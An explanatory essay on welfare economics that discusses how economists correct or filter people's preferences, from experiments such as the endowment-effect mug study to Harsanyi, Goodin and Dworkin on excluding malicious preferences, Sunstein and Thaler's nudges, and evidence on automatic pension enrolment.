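# Laundered and purified preferences in welfare economics and public policy

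## Why economists came to doubt that choices show what people want

Welfare economics studies whether a tax, a regulation or a new railway leaves people better or worse off. Most economists judge this by preference satisfaction, the standard on which a person is better off the more she gets of what she prefers. They usually infer her preferences from her choices rather than asking her, and they call preferences inferred this way revealed preferences. If a commuter pays £6 for the train when a slower bus on the same route costs £3, an economist infers that the quicker journey is worth at least £3 extra to her. A cost-benefit analysis adds up such amounts for everyone a project affects and compares the total with the project's cost. This is how preference satisfaction usually enters public decisions.

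People's choices are often inconsistent. In many experiments by psychologists and economists, people seem to want different things depending on how a question is worded or the time of day. Some economists and philosophers therefore correct preferences before counting them. "Purified preferences" are the ones a person would have acted on without errors of reasoning, information, attention or self-control. "Laundered preferences" is a broader term for the preferences that remain after an analyst has excluded or changed some because they are misinformed or morally objectionable.

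### The consistency that the standard requires

Preference satisfaction appeals to economists partly because they would rather not judge whether, say, opera is better than football. Under this standard, they need only observe which one people choose when they could have either. But this works only if a person's choices form a ranking, and economists usually assume that her preferences meet four conditions.

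Preferences have to be complete, so that for any two options a person either prefers one or does not mind which she gets. Someone choosing lunch can normally manage this, but someone choosing between a job near her parents and a job abroad may be unable to rank them at all. That is different from not minding, and it leaves the analyst with no preference to satisfy. Preferences also have to be transitive, so that if she prefers the first flat she views to the second, and the second to the third, she prefers the first to the third. If her preferences are not transitive, there may be no flat she likes best, since for each one there is another she would rather have.

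Stability requires that a preference not change without a reason. A traveller who wants the aisle seat when she books still wants it when she boards. This matters for policy because a pension scheme based on today's choices pays out decades later. Finally, preferences have to be independent of context, which means that the ranking does not change with features of the situation that have no bearing on the chooser's interests. A diner who prefers the fish to the pasta does so whichever is listed first on the menu. A choice that does change with such features is called a context-dependent choice. The standard example is a cafeteria whose customers take more of whatever food is displayed prominently.

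These conditions ensure that a person has one ranking of the options for the analyst to find. They don't require good taste or prudence, so someone who always prefers crisps to apples, whatever the setting, satisfies them.

### A mug, a snack and four gambles

The best-known failure of context-independence comes from an experiment with coffee mugs. In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) randomly divided 77 Canadian students into three groups. Sellers received a mug and marked whether they would sell it at each of a series of prices from $0 to $9.25. Choosers, who had no mug, marked whether they would rather have one or the cash at each price. Buyers marked whether they would pay each price with their own money. The median valuation was $7.12 among sellers, $3.12 among choosers and $2.87 among buyers.

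Sellers and choosers faced the same decision. Each student would leave with either a mug or a sum of money, so differences in wealth cannot explain the gap between the two groups. Confusion about the procedure also seems an unlikely explanation. In an earlier session, students traded tokens that the experimenter would redeem for a fixed sum, and about as many tokens changed hands as theory predicts. Under the same trading rules, mugs changed hands at only a fifth of the predicted rate, and repeating the market did not bring the rate closer to the prediction.

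This complicates cost-benefit analysis. An agency valuing a marsh can ask what residents would pay to keep it or what they would accept as compensation for losing it, and analysts had long assumed that the two amounts would differ too little to matter in practice. In the mug experiment, however, the owners' figure was more than twice the choosers'.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, grant that being told "this is yours" is a poor reason to double one's valuation, but point out that this doesn't settle whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. Kahneman and his co-authors favoured a third possibility, that such gaps are not mistakes, because people really do value a thing more once giving it up would count as a loss. If they are right, an analyst who "corrects" the sellers' valuation down to $3.12 disregards something the sellers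 care about.

In the second case, Read and van Leeuwen's *Predicting Hunger* (1998), 200 employees of Amsterdam firms were offered a free snack and chose a week ahead between fruit and things like Mars bars and crisps. Half chose just after lunch and half in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier. Within each group, half were told the snack would arrive after lunch and half in the late afternoon. Among those expecting a late-afternoon delivery, 39 of 50 picked an unhealthy snack if they chose while hungry, against 27 of 50 if they chose after lunch. For after-lunch deliveries, the figures were 22 of 50 and 13 of 50. A worker's hunger today has very little bearing on what she should eat next week, yet it affected choices for both delivery times.

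When the researchers came back with the snacks, they let everyone choose again on the spot. Of those who had picked fruit, between 62 and 82 per cent, depending on the group, switched to something unhealthy, and almost nobody switched the other way. In every group at least seven in ten ended up taking junk food, so the choices made while hungry were the better forecast of what people took on the day. This makes it harder to argue that hunger distorted people's choices and that the ones made after lunch showed what they really wanted. Read and van Leeuwen start from the principle that the preferences that should count are those a person will have when the consequences arrive, which seems to favour the Mars bar. But they also suggest that people choosing in advance were trying to impose some self-control on their later selves, which would be a reason to favour the apple. The data do not settle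 which of these preferences an analyst should use.

The French economist Maurice Allais devised the third case, which concerns risk, in the early 1950s. It needs one more consistency condition, from expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice between gambles. In this theory, a person values a gamble by multiplying the utility of each prize by its probability and adding up the results. Here is the version that Infante and colleagues discuss.

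| | Chance of $2,500,000 | Chance of $500,000 | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Gamble 2 | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| Gamble 3 | 0 | 11% | 89% |
| Gamble 4 | 10% | 0 | 90% |

Many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, since half a million for certain is hard to turn down, and prefer Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, since 10 and 11 per cent look much alike and the prize is five times larger. (So did the statistician Leonard Savage, though he later changed his mind about Gamble 4.) No assignment of utilities allows both answers. Write L for the large prize, M for the half million and u for utility. Preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 means

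u(M) > 0.10 u(L) + 0.89 u(M) + 0.01 u(0),

and taking 0.89 u(M) from both sides leaves 0.11 u(M) > 0.10 u(L) + 0.01 u(0). Preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 means 0.10 u(L) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(M) + 0.89 u(0), and taking 0.89 u(0) from both sides leaves exactly the opposite inequality. Gambles 3 and 4 are simply Gambles 1 and 2 with an 89 per cent chance of half a million swapped for an 89 per cent chance of nothing. Since the swap is the same on both sides, the theory does not allow it to reverse the ranking.

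Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022) pooled 81 experiments from 29 studies in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* and concluded that the Allais pattern is fragile. It tends to appear when the prizes are huge and hypothetical, and it can reverse when the riskier gamble splits its probability evenly between the best and worst outcomes. In one laboratory experiment they cite, with small real prizes, only 6 of 74 participants contradicted expected utility theory in either direction. *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020) reran a well-known set of problems about risk that Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. In that study, which included 4,098 people in 19 countries, 12 of the 13 contrasts tested held up. These results are compatible, because people around the world seem to give similar answers to questions about hypothetical money,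 and those answers don't show how people behave when the money is real and modest.

The fragility of the Allais pattern is itself a problem for revealed preference. In the basic version of John Conlisk's 1989 experiments, which Blavatskyy and colleagues re-analysed, 43.6 per cent of 236 respondents gave the Allais answers and 6.8 per cent gave the opposite inconsistent pair. When he presented the gambles in three steps to 212 respondents, with the same prizes and overall odds, the shares were 10.8 and 17.0 per cent. Attitudes to the same risks changed with the presentation, so an analyst who wants to know how much risk people will bear has to choose a presentation first.

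### Why an inconsistency does not locate the error

The choices in all three cases violate the usual standard of rationality, but that standard doesn't determine which choice was the mistake. Expected utility theory allows someone to choose either Gambles 1 and 3 or Gambles 2 and 4.

Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, illustrate the problem with a person who chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x. These choices are intransitive, and reversing any one of them would make them transitive. But y comes top of her ranking if the first is reversed, z if the second is, and x if the third is. Any of the three options can therefore come out as what she "really" wants, depending on which choice the analyst corrects. Dietrich and colleagues argue that the analyst must find a specific error in the mental processing behind a particular choice,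 and that showing the choices break a rule such as transitivity is not enough.

It is sometimes easy to tell that a choice is a mistake. Infante and colleagues give the example of retail energy markets, where competing suppliers sell the same product under different tariffs. Customers often fail to find the cheapest supplier when tariffs are complicated. Suppose one electricity tariff costs £100 a year plus 25p a unit and another costs £250 plus 18p. A household that uses 3,000 units pays £850 on the first and £790 on the second. If it picks the first because the fixed charge is smaller, it pays £60 extra for identical electricity, and hardly anyone would object to calling that a mistake.

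The case is easy because price ranks the tariffs regardless of how the customer perceives them, and we can safely assume that she would rather pay less for the same thing. No comparable measure ranks a mug against $5, or an apple against a Mars bar. Much of the later argument is about how many real decisions resemble the choice of tariff rather than the choice between the mug and the money.

Many economists nonetheless hoped to treat the hard cases like the easy one. They supposed that stable preferences, which they called latent preferences, lie behind a person's inconsistent choices. Dietrich and colleagues explain why this is attractive. If policy aims to satisfy latent preferences instead of revealed ones, economists can keep most of the formal methods of welfare economics and still claim to respect each person's own judgement of what is good for her. But they then need a theory of error,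 drawn from psychology, to identify which choices don't reflect her latent preferences.

### Mistaken preferences and objectionable ones

So far, the reason for correcting a preference has been that it rests on a mistake. An older and quite different reason is that the preference is morally objectionable, and the word "laundering" is used for correction on either ground.

A man who buys a supplement because he believes it will cure his arthritis wants less pain, and he would presumably keep his money if he knew it did nothing. Another man would, out of spite, pay £500 to see his neighbour's shop fail. He may have all the relevant facts, and his preferences may be complete, transitive, stable and the same in every context. A cost-benefit analysis that includes everything people would pay for counts his £500 in favour of closing the shop.

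An analyst can leave out the spiteful neighbour's £500 for moral reasons, but not because he has made an error. The neighbour may reject the moral standard, and it applies even if the shop's failure would make him happier. To show that the supplement buyer is mistaken, by contrast, the analyst needs evidence about what the buyer believes and what he would choose if he knew better, which the buyer could in principle confirm.

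An analyst's reason for setting aside someone's choice matters, because calling the choice a mistake sounds gentler than overruling it. Infante and colleagues give the example of a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate. The child is not making a mistake, since the pleasure is real and the child understands every reason it is capable of understanding. The parent is overruling the child for its own good. A policy-maker who describes adults' choices as errors looks more like a helper than like such a parent, which gives advocates of a policy some incentive to find errors.

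Writers on the problem disagree about which of these corrections, if any, a policy-maker should make. The economist John Harsanyi and the political theorist Robert Goodin would exclude certain preferences, such as malicious ones, before adding up anyone's welfare. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler would steer people towards the options those people would judge better for themselves, while leaving every option open. Other economists try to estimate how far a mistake shifts behaviour and subtract that shift when calculating a policy's benefits. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel still treat choices as the evidence but rely only on those that do not conflict. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden deny that people have underlying, consistent preferences for the analyst to recover. Sugden would instead judge arrangements by the options they give people, whatever people choose. Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman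 doubt that inconsistent choices are irrational.

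## Excluding some preferences before counting them: Harsanyi and Goodin

As a utilitarian, Harsanyi judged a policy by the sum of everyone's well-being, counting each person equally. Nineteenth-century utilitarians had measured well-being by pleasure and pain, but Harsanyi measured it by how far people get what they prefer. He defended this measure in "Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour", an essay that Sen and Williams (1982) reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond*. He held that only a person's own wants can determine what is good or bad for her, a principle he called preference autonomy.

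Harsanyi argued that people can want things that are bad for them, even though the opposite seems to follow. When we say that a friend wants something bad for him, we mean, on Harsanyi's account, that what the friend is now trying to get conflicts with his own deeper preferences.

### Manifest and true preferences

Harsanyi calls the preferences a person shows in her behaviour her manifest preferences. These may rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotions that prevent clear thinking. Her true preferences are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and was in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. Harsanyi wanted only true preferences to count towards social utility.

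Harsanyi's later paper *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* uses the term "informed preferences" and gives the example of Ron, who has pneumonia and wants medicine B because he thinks it is the best treatment. Medicine A is actually the best treatment, and B would do nothing for him. Ron's manifest preference is for B, but he would ask for A if he knew the medical facts.

Addiction is harder, because an addict may already know that the drug could ruin his health and family life, that he enjoys it, and that withdrawal would be miserable. Harsanyi leaves the verdict to the addict's considered judgement. If the addict decides after careful thought that he would be better off without the drug, that is his informed preference, even if he keeps giving in, and his willingness to seek medical help is evidence of it. If he decides after equally careful thought to carry on, the analyst has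 to accept that too. Harsanyi mentions Freud, who refused strong painkillers in his last illness because he preferred thinking in torment to being unable to think clearly.

Harsanyi also excludes preferences he considers spurious, such as a compulsive hand-washer's wish to wash again, or a taste that someone has talked himself into because it is fashionable. This exclusion does more than correct mistakes of fact or logic, since the hand-washer may know that his hands are clean. The analyst has to distinguish a compulsion from a strong but ordinary liking, and Harsanyi treats the difference as obvious.

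He acknowledges that nobody can observe informed preferences directly. This hardly matters for Ron, because we can safely assume he wants to get well. But the analyst has much less evidence about the informed preferences of an addict who has never sought help.

### Malice that survives full information

None of this deals with the man who would pay to see his neighbour's shop fail, since he may not be mistaken about anything. Harsanyi therefore argued separately for excluding preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He held that a utilitarian tries to satisfy other people's preferences out of goodwill and human sympathy, and that no amount of goodwill towards one man can oblige anyone to help him hurt another. Harsanyi excludes only the hostile part of the spiteful man's personality. The man remains a member of the moral community, so his health and income count like anyone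 else's.

Harsanyi admitted that this exclusion lacked a firm boundary. The German philosopher Leonard Nelson had proposed that we need to respect only legitimate interests, but he gave no clear test of legitimacy, and Harsanyi left the problem for another occasion. Sadism is easy to classify without a test, but a worker's resentment of a colleague's higher pay for the same job is harder, because it may be envy or a sense of unfairness.

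Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, uses an example from the economist Amartya Sen to show why someone might want to exclude certain preferences. Two situations give two people the same levels of satisfaction. In one, the government has taxed the richer person to help the poorer. In the other, it has let the poorer person torture the richer, which the poorer person enjoys. Someone who looks only at levels of satisfaction has to call the two situations equally good.

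The philosopher R.M. Hare dismissed cases of this kind as fantasies, arguing that no actual Nazi wanted to be rid of Jews intensely enough to outweigh their suffering. But Chang points out that the preferences need not be so intense if the persecutors are numerous and the victims few. He adds that prejudice could change the outcome of much more ordinary decisions, such as whether to restrict immigration.

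### Filtering preferences as they enter the decision

Goodin (1995) raises the same problem in *Laundering preferences*, a chapter of *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy*. He calls a morality "want-regarding" if it judges outcomes by whether people get what they want. He objects that such a morality cannot distinguish the satisfaction of a starving person who gets food from that of a sadist who gets his way.

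The usual remedy is to give people rights, which rule out certain policies however many people want them. Goodin calls this an output filter. He prefers an input filter, which leaves certain preferences out of the sum before anyone compares policies. Suppose a town's majority despises a minority. A right of residence would stop the majority from expelling the minority, but the majority's hostility would still count when the council decided which district should get the new park. Goodin adds that a state which counts the wish to humiliate people has already shown them disrespect, even if a right then prevents the humiliation.

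Goodin tries to justify filtering preferences by appealing to people's own preferences. Some of his grounds resemble Harsanyi's correction for error, since people often choose in ignorance and their choices then misrepresent what they want. People also have preferences about their preferences, as a smoker does who wishes he didn't crave cigarettes. Some people have such preferences without acknowledging them. Goodin borrows the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's example of a driver who understands the risks and still won't wear a seat belt, although his plans and commitments depend on his staying healthy. In each case a policy-maker overrides one of a person's preferences for the sake of another that matters more to that person.

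To exclude meddlesome preferences, Goodin relies mainly on mutual restraint. Each of us might agree to give up our wishes about how others live if they give up theirs about how we live. He also adopts Harsanyi's argument that we add up people's preferences out of sympathy for them, and that sympathy gives us no reason to include cruel ones.

Goodin's argument about the sadist is less convincing. It builds on Hegel's idea that a master gets no real satisfaction from power over someone he treats as a thing. If society gave people no more dignity than dogs, he reasons, kicking a man would be no more satisfying than kicking a dog, so the sadist's preference implies that public policy should respect human dignity. This shows at most that the sadist wants a victim with dignity to lose, and a bully who enjoys humiliating a respected colleague has no reason to want a rule that stops him.

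Goodin thinks people could accept the filter by their own standards, because the policy-maker appeals to preferences they actually have and disregards some of their votes without forcing them to do anything. They may later be grateful, and can vote the policy-maker out if they are not. He also points out that people already launder some of their own preferences when they make decisions together. Anthropologists in Thailand found that villagers often voted on public works differently from how they had said they would, and that values concerning the whole community became more important during the discussions.

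His other example is about discounting future benefits. Based on mid-century mortality figures, the risk of dying would by itself justify a forty-year-old American in discounting them by about 0.4 per cent a year, and an Indian of the same age by 2.15 per cent. Yet voters support projects that will bring few benefits until after their deaths.

This evidence shows that people express different preferences in public than in private, but they may still hold the private ones. Goodin's practical proposal has the same limit. He would bar legislators from giving racist reasons in debate, but concedes that they could still pass racist bills. He thinks the rule is valuable because it spares people an official insult.

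Goodin also concedes that mutual restraint gives a majority no reason to accept a filter if it is quite sure that it will never need a small minority's forbearance. Only moral principles that the majority already holds can then explain why it would accept one. He grants that more thorough laundering may need ideals that don't come from anyone's wants. Most smokers who want to quit could probably accept the filter by their own standards. It is much harder to show that a committed bigot could, and bigoted preferences are the reason Goodin wanted a filter.

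### Wants about what other people get

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed a broader exclusion, which Chang sets out and revises. Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which are for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, from external preferences, which are about the goods or opportunities other people get. A white applicant might favour a law school that excludes black students because the exclusion improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he despises them, which is an external one. Dworkin would count only personal preferences, and he described counting external ones as "double counting".

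An example shows how excluding some preferences affects the totals. Three neighbours vote on a wheelchair ramp for their village hall, which would cost each of them £20. Ada uses a wheelchair and values the ramp at £120. Ben, who wheels in the tea urn on Saturdays, values it at £30. Carl would never use it, and he dislikes Ada so much that he would pay £110 to keep her out. Assume a pound matters equally to all three.

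| | Use of the ramp | Share of cost | Spite | Total with spite | Total without spite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | +£120 | −£20 | 0 | +£100 | +£100 |
| Ben | +£30 | −£20 | 0 | +£10 | +£10 |
| Carl | 0 | −£20 | −£110 | −£130 | −£20 |
| All three | +£150 | −£60 | −£110 | −£20 | +£90 |

The ramp wins a vote by two to one, but a cost-benefit analysis that includes Carl's spite gives it a net loss of £20. Excluding the spite turns this into a net benefit of £90. That figure still includes Carl's £20 share of the cost, because his reluctance to pay for something he won't use has nothing to do with Ada.

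In practice Carl would probably not mention Ada. He would say that the ramp was ugly and put his objection at £130. An analyst could not easily divide that figure into cost and spite. Dworkin thought that democratic voting could not separate the personal and external parts of people's preferences either, and he defended individual rights partly for that reason. Goodin considers output filters such as rights second best, but rights work even when nobody can tell why Carl objects.

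Suppose that Ben is Ada's brother and would pay a further £40 for her sake. Harsanyi's essay excludes only hostile preferences, so Ben's £40 counts and the ramp is worth £130. Dworkin would leave it out, because the sum already includes what the ramp is worth to Ada. If the village counted Ben's £40, a second wheelchair user with the same need but no brother would have a weaker claim than Ada because fewer people were fond of her. Harsanyi later adopted Dworkin's view that all external preferences should be excluded, including kind ones.

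The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart replied that leaving out Ben's £40 is undercounting. Ben cares about Ada, and ignoring this seems to deny him the equal concern that Dworkin wants for everyone. Chang agrees that the "double counting" objection assumes what it is supposed to prove, because the £40 looks like a duplicate only to someone who has already decided that it shouldn't count. Dworkin later said that he meant the phrase to summarise his argument.

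Dworkin's fuller argument concerns preferences that express a political theory. A Nazi may want Jews to get less. This wish conflicts with the utilitarian principle that everyone's preferences weigh the same, and Dworkin concluded that a utilitarian cannot consistently be neutral towards it. Chang doubts that this is a strict contradiction, since a utilitarian could think the Nazi wrong and still count his wish. But then the best policy would depend on how popular a false theory was.

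Chang would exclude external preferences because they involve unequal concern for other people. This covers favouritism towards one's own race, even when it isn't based on a political theory. But he would still count moral preferences about one's own life. Some environmentalists get satisfaction from recycling because of their convictions, and a planner who ignored that satisfaction would have a reason to discourage them from recycling. By the same reasoning, Ben is free to spend £40 of his own money on Ada, but his fondness for her should not affect how the village spends its money.

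### Whether the filter brings in a standard of its own

Critics object that an analyst cannot find these exclusions in people's preferences and has to bring in a standard from elsewhere. The legal scholar Donald Regan (1985) made this objection to true preferences in *On Preferences and Promises*. He accepts correcting preferences in easy cases, such as when Jones wants to go to Chicago to see his friend Brown and doesn't know that Brown has moved to Los Angeles. His harder case is a woman who wants artistic achievement for its own sake, but acquired the desire in childhood because she was mistaken about what would please her parents. The only ultimate preference she actually has is for art. Regan asks what good it would do her to satisfy a different preference that she would have had after correction.

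The natural answer is that she would be happier. Regan points out that this answer replaces preference with happiness as the standard. The answer may also be false, because her corrected preferences could be harder to satisfy than her current ones.

Harsanyi's best reply is to make his theory less ambitious. Correcting Jones or Ron requires no outside standard, because the analyst only helps them get what they already want. For ultimate preferences, Harsanyi can rely on a condition from his own earlier work, quoted by Chang, that the person would approve of the correction after learning of the mistake and the harm it would probably do him. If the artist learns where her ambition came from and keeps it, the analyst should leave it alone.

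Carl would not approve of excluding his spite, so this reply does not justify excluding malice. In the introduction to their volume, Sen and Williams ask how far a theorist can redefine "utility" and still call the result utilitarianism. They mention the economist Peter Hammond, who revises preferences to take account of rights and admits that the resulting "utility" may have little to do with what individuals prefer.

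A defender of the filter should concede that its standard doesn't come from Carl's preferences, but neither does the rule that everyone's preferences count equally. Whoever adds up the villagers' preferences needs a reason for doing so, and if that reason is goodwill towards all of them, it doesn't justify counting the £110 that Carl would pay to hurt Ada. Chang accepts that his theory is no longer utilitarian in the usual sense, because he considers the source of people's satisfaction as well as the amount.

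Other reasons for adding up preferences support the filter less readily. In 1953 Harsanyi had derived utilitarianism from the choice a self-interested person would make without knowing whose position she would occupy. She might turn out to be Carl, so she has some reason to give weight to his frustration. The legal scholar Eric Rakowski argued that excluding external preferences abandons the idea that motivates utilitarianism, and Chang agrees that this would be correct if that idea came from Harsanyi's 1953 argument. The case for the filter therefore depends on treating goodwill, or equal concern, as the reason for counting preferences.

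### Whether correcting preferences leads back to happiness

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng accepted Harsanyi's step from actual to informed preferences, and argued in 1999 that the same reasoning leads to happiness as the standard. His argument relies on avoiding double counting. Ng counts any happiness Ben would get from seeing Ada use the ramp, but he leaves out the £40 if Ben would pay it without being any happier, because Ada's gain is already in the sum. He would also discount informed preferences that reflect irrational tendencies, such as giving too little weight to one's own future. Ng concludes that happiness is what remains once the analyst has removed ignorance, double counting and irrationality, although he allows that in practice it may usually be best to satisfy people's preferences.

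Ng's standard doesn't remove the problem of malice. If the ramp made Carl miserable, his misery would be as real as Ben's pleasure, and excluding it would again require a separate argument like Harsanyi's.

The best reply to Ng comes from Harsanyi's later paper, where he explains why he rejects happiness as the standard. We want some things to be true, not just to feel true. We want other people's love and respect, and we do not want to live in a fool's paradise, even one that felt exactly like the real thing. Parents who make sacrifices for their children do so mainly for the children's happiness rather than their own.

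Ng can answer the case of the parents by pointing out that the children's happiness already counts, but this doesn't work for a woman who wants her friends' affection to be real. Her preference is about her own life, so including it wouldn't count anyone's welfare twice, and she may well still have it if she were fully informed and thought carefully. Ng could exclude it only by calling it irrational because it aims at something other than happiness, but that assumes only happiness matters, which is the point in dispute.

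The philosopher Richard Arneson proposed a standard that counts this preference but excludes Ben's £40. In the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve's description, Arneson equates a person's welfare with the satisfaction of the preferences she would have on her own behalf after ideally extended deliberation, in a calm mood, with full information and no errors of reasoning. This standard both corrects errors and excludes preferences about other people. Applying it requires deciding which preferences concern a person's own life, and Chang notes that Dworkin never said exactly what counts as a "good" for the person who wants it. A painter, for example, may want people to admire her pictures after her death. An analyst who counts that as a preference about her own life will find it hard to explain why a father's wish for his daughter's success is not also about his.

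## Steering choices while leaving options open: Sunstein and Thaler

Harsanyi and Goodin wanted to correct preferences before adding them up. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler proposed to act earlier, by changing the setting in which people choose. They called this libertarian paternalism. It is paternalist because the designer of the setting, the "choice architect", tries to influence people for their own good, and libertarian because everyone remains free to choose something else. They set out the idea in two articles in 2003 and made it famous with their 2008 book *Nudge*. A nudge is any feature of a setting that shifts choices predictably without forbidding any option or changing prices much.

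### The cafeteria argument

In *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not an Oxymoron*, Sunstein and Thaler (2003) describe a company cafeteria where customers take more of whatever food comes first. The food has to come in some order, so the cafeteria's director will influence what customers eat whatever she does. Sunstein and Thaler consider four policies for her. She could pick the order that she thinks leaves customers best off, pick one at random, try to make customers as obese as possible, or try to give them what they would choose on their own.

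Nobody defends the malicious policy, and few would defend the random one. Opponents of paternalism would tell the cafeteria director to give customers what they would choose on their own, but Sunstein and Thaler think she often can't. Suppose a customer takes an apple when the fruit comes first and a brownie when the desserts do. A cafeteria must serve food in some order, so the director cannot find out what this customer would take if the order had no influence. Sunstein and Thaler conclude that in such cases people's true "preferences" do not formally exist, so the director may as well try to help.

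Sunstein and Thaler add that putting the fruit first coerces nobody. They also argue that people do not always choose what is best for them, just as chess novices do not always find the best moves. In a study by Thaler and the economist Shlomo Benartzi, employees compared the retirement income they could expect from their own portfolio with that from an unlabelled one, which was the median portfolio among their colleagues. Only 20 per cent preferred their own.

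The fact that influence is unavoidable doesn't show that paternalism is. Sunstein and Thaler define a policy as paternalistic if it tries to influence people's choices in a way that will make them better off. A cafeteria director who puts the soup first because the only socket is at that end of the counter influences what people eat without trying to make them better off. The cafeteria example supports a weaker conclusion, that if she must pick an order and has no other reason to prefer one, choosing out of concern for her customers is better than choosing at random. That may be enough for a cafeteria, but it is less reassuring when the planner has interests of her own. Sunstein and Thaler accept that governments run a real risk of mistakes and overreach, but they think the freedom to opt out reduces that risk.

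The argument also doesn't cover optional steering. Thaler and Sunstein (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism*, discuss, for example, moving the desserts to a separate location, so that diners have to get up again after the main course. They defend the move by appealing to diners who would eat a cake in front of them but could resist it with a little help. It also inconveniences diners who simply wanted cake.

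### Better off by whose judgement

In 2003 Thaler and Sunstein wanted to measure whether people are better off "as objectively as possible". By 2008 their stated aim was to make choosers better off "as judged by themselves". In both versions, a choice is inferior if the person would have chosen differently with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. This test is close to Harsanyi's account of true preferences.

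Some choices clearly fail the test. When American tax law began to let employees pay for parking out of untaxed income, the University of Chicago switched everyone over unless they objected. Parking cost up to $1,200 a year, so the saving was substantial. Like the electricity tariffs, the two arrangements differed only in price, so a professor who had to return a form to switch, and didn't, would have paid more for the same parking.

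The cafeteria case is harder because the customer already knows what an apple is, and if she has no preference before the food is laid out, more information and willpower might not give her one. Critics later developed this point with a thought experiment about a perfect reasoner choosing lunch.

Thaler and Sunstein suggest three rules for planners who cannot measure welfare directly. A planner could copy what most people choose when they have to choose explicitly, but those choices may depend on the starting point. She could require everyone to choose, although they may choose without knowing much. Or she could pick the arrangement that the fewest people opt out of. This last rule is easy to apply, but if people stay with defaults out of inertia, a low opt-out rate is weak evidence that they are satisfied.

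"As judged by themselves" also leaves open whether the relevant judgement is the one people make before the nudge or after it. Sunstein (2017) takes up this question through invented cases in *'Better Off, As Judged By Themselves'*, a response to criticism from Sugden. Edna, a professor, thinks joining her university's retirement plan is a terrific idea but never gets round to it. She is glad when the university starts enrolling staff automatically. Sunstein compares this kind of help to a satnav, which picks the route after the driver has picked the destination. Ted, a smoker who has failed to quit, succeeds because of gruesome pictures on the packet. Both Edna and Ted wanted the outcome before the nudge and are pleased with it afterwards, so it makes no difference which judgement is used.

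Sunstein thinks people like Ted are common. In a survey he calls preliminary, he asked about 200 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, whether they had a self-control issue, and 70 per cent agreed. But most of those who agreed did so only "somewhat", and he began the question by telling them that many people believe they have such an issue.

Another example is Mary, who likes whichever health insurance plan is her default. If she starts with a cheap plan with limited cover, she has no interest in switching, but she would also like an expensive plan with generous cover if that were the default. Sunstein concedes that either default leaves her better off as judged by herself, so the choice architect has to investigate her welfare directly or find out what informed people typically select when they choose actively. That criterion of self-judged welfare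 still excludes a plan that Mary would come to dislike.

This concession is larger than it may seem. The phrase "as judged by themselves" was meant to discipline planners by tying them to the chooser's own view, but the judgment in Mary's case depends mostly on the planner's view of health insurance. The cafeteria argument was designed for cases like hers, in which preferences depend on how the options are arranged. Steering is hardest to avoid in these cases, but "as judged by themselves" also gives planners less clear guidance. Retirement saving looked like an exception. Many workers seemed to want to save, as Edna did, and they needed some default because so many of them did nothing.

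### What automatic enrolment did to saving

A 401(k) is an American workplace retirement plan. The worker contributes a share of her pay, and the employer often matches part of it, for example by adding 50 cents per dollar up to a limit. Traditionally a worker had to fill in a form to join. Under automatic enrolment the employer signs her up at a default contribution rate unless she opts out. Thaler and Sunstein report that initial enrolment jumped from 49 to 86 per cent in one such change, which the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied in 2001. Thaler and Sunstein believed that most employees would join anyway if they thought about it and didn't lose the form.

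Governments have since taken up the idea. Britain and New Zealand automatically enrol workers in retirement savings plans, and the United States now requires most new 401(k) plans to do the same. But automatic enrolment does not necessarily make people save more over their working lives.

Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, examined nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. They compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. For each employee, they calculated the constant contribution rate that would have produced the same retirement balance when she left the firm, after withdrawals and counting only the employer contributions she was entitled to keep. The average gain was 0.6 per cent of income by this method, compared with 2.6 per cent by a calculation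 in the style of the early research.

For someone earning $50,000 a year, that means saving an extra $300 a year, not $1,300. Over forty years, at a constant salary and a 5 per cent return, the extra savings would come to about $36,000 instead of $157,000.

Much of the difference arises because the comparison group, employees hired under the old rules, raised their own contributions over time and closed a good part of the gap. Many employees in both groups also left before they had earned the right to keep the employer's match, and those who left withdrew 42 per cent of the money in their accounts as cash. The automatic increases also disappointed. An earlier scheme had asked workers to commit in advance to saving more with each pay rise, and at the first company to try it, those who volunteered went from saving 3.5 per cent of pay to 11.6 per cent. But when 21 firms made increases the default,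 only 43 per cent of employees accepted the first one and 29 per cent the third.

Nine firms is a small sample, and the estimate assumes that people who change jobs find the same kind of plan and behave the same way. People in plans run by the investment company Vanguard accept automatic increases at a higher rate. Using Vanguard's rates raises the estimated gain from combining the two policies from 0.8 to 1.1 per cent of income, still well short of the early extrapolations.

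Choukhmane (2025), in *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, found a similar pattern across a larger set of employers, using data from over 100 American plans and a representative British panel. He reproduced the large gains after 12 months, but by 36 months the average increase was modest. Automatic enrolment still made savings significantly less unequal. A 2019 draft by Choukhmane shows one way people offset the policy. Britain phased in its law by employer size, so some workers moved from a firm that had to enrol them to one that did not yet have to. In the new job they were about 13 percentage points less likely to participate than colleagues whose previous employer had not been covered, and their contributions were lower by 0.35 per cent of pay. If automatic enrolment had taught them a habit of saving, they should have saved more than those colleagues.

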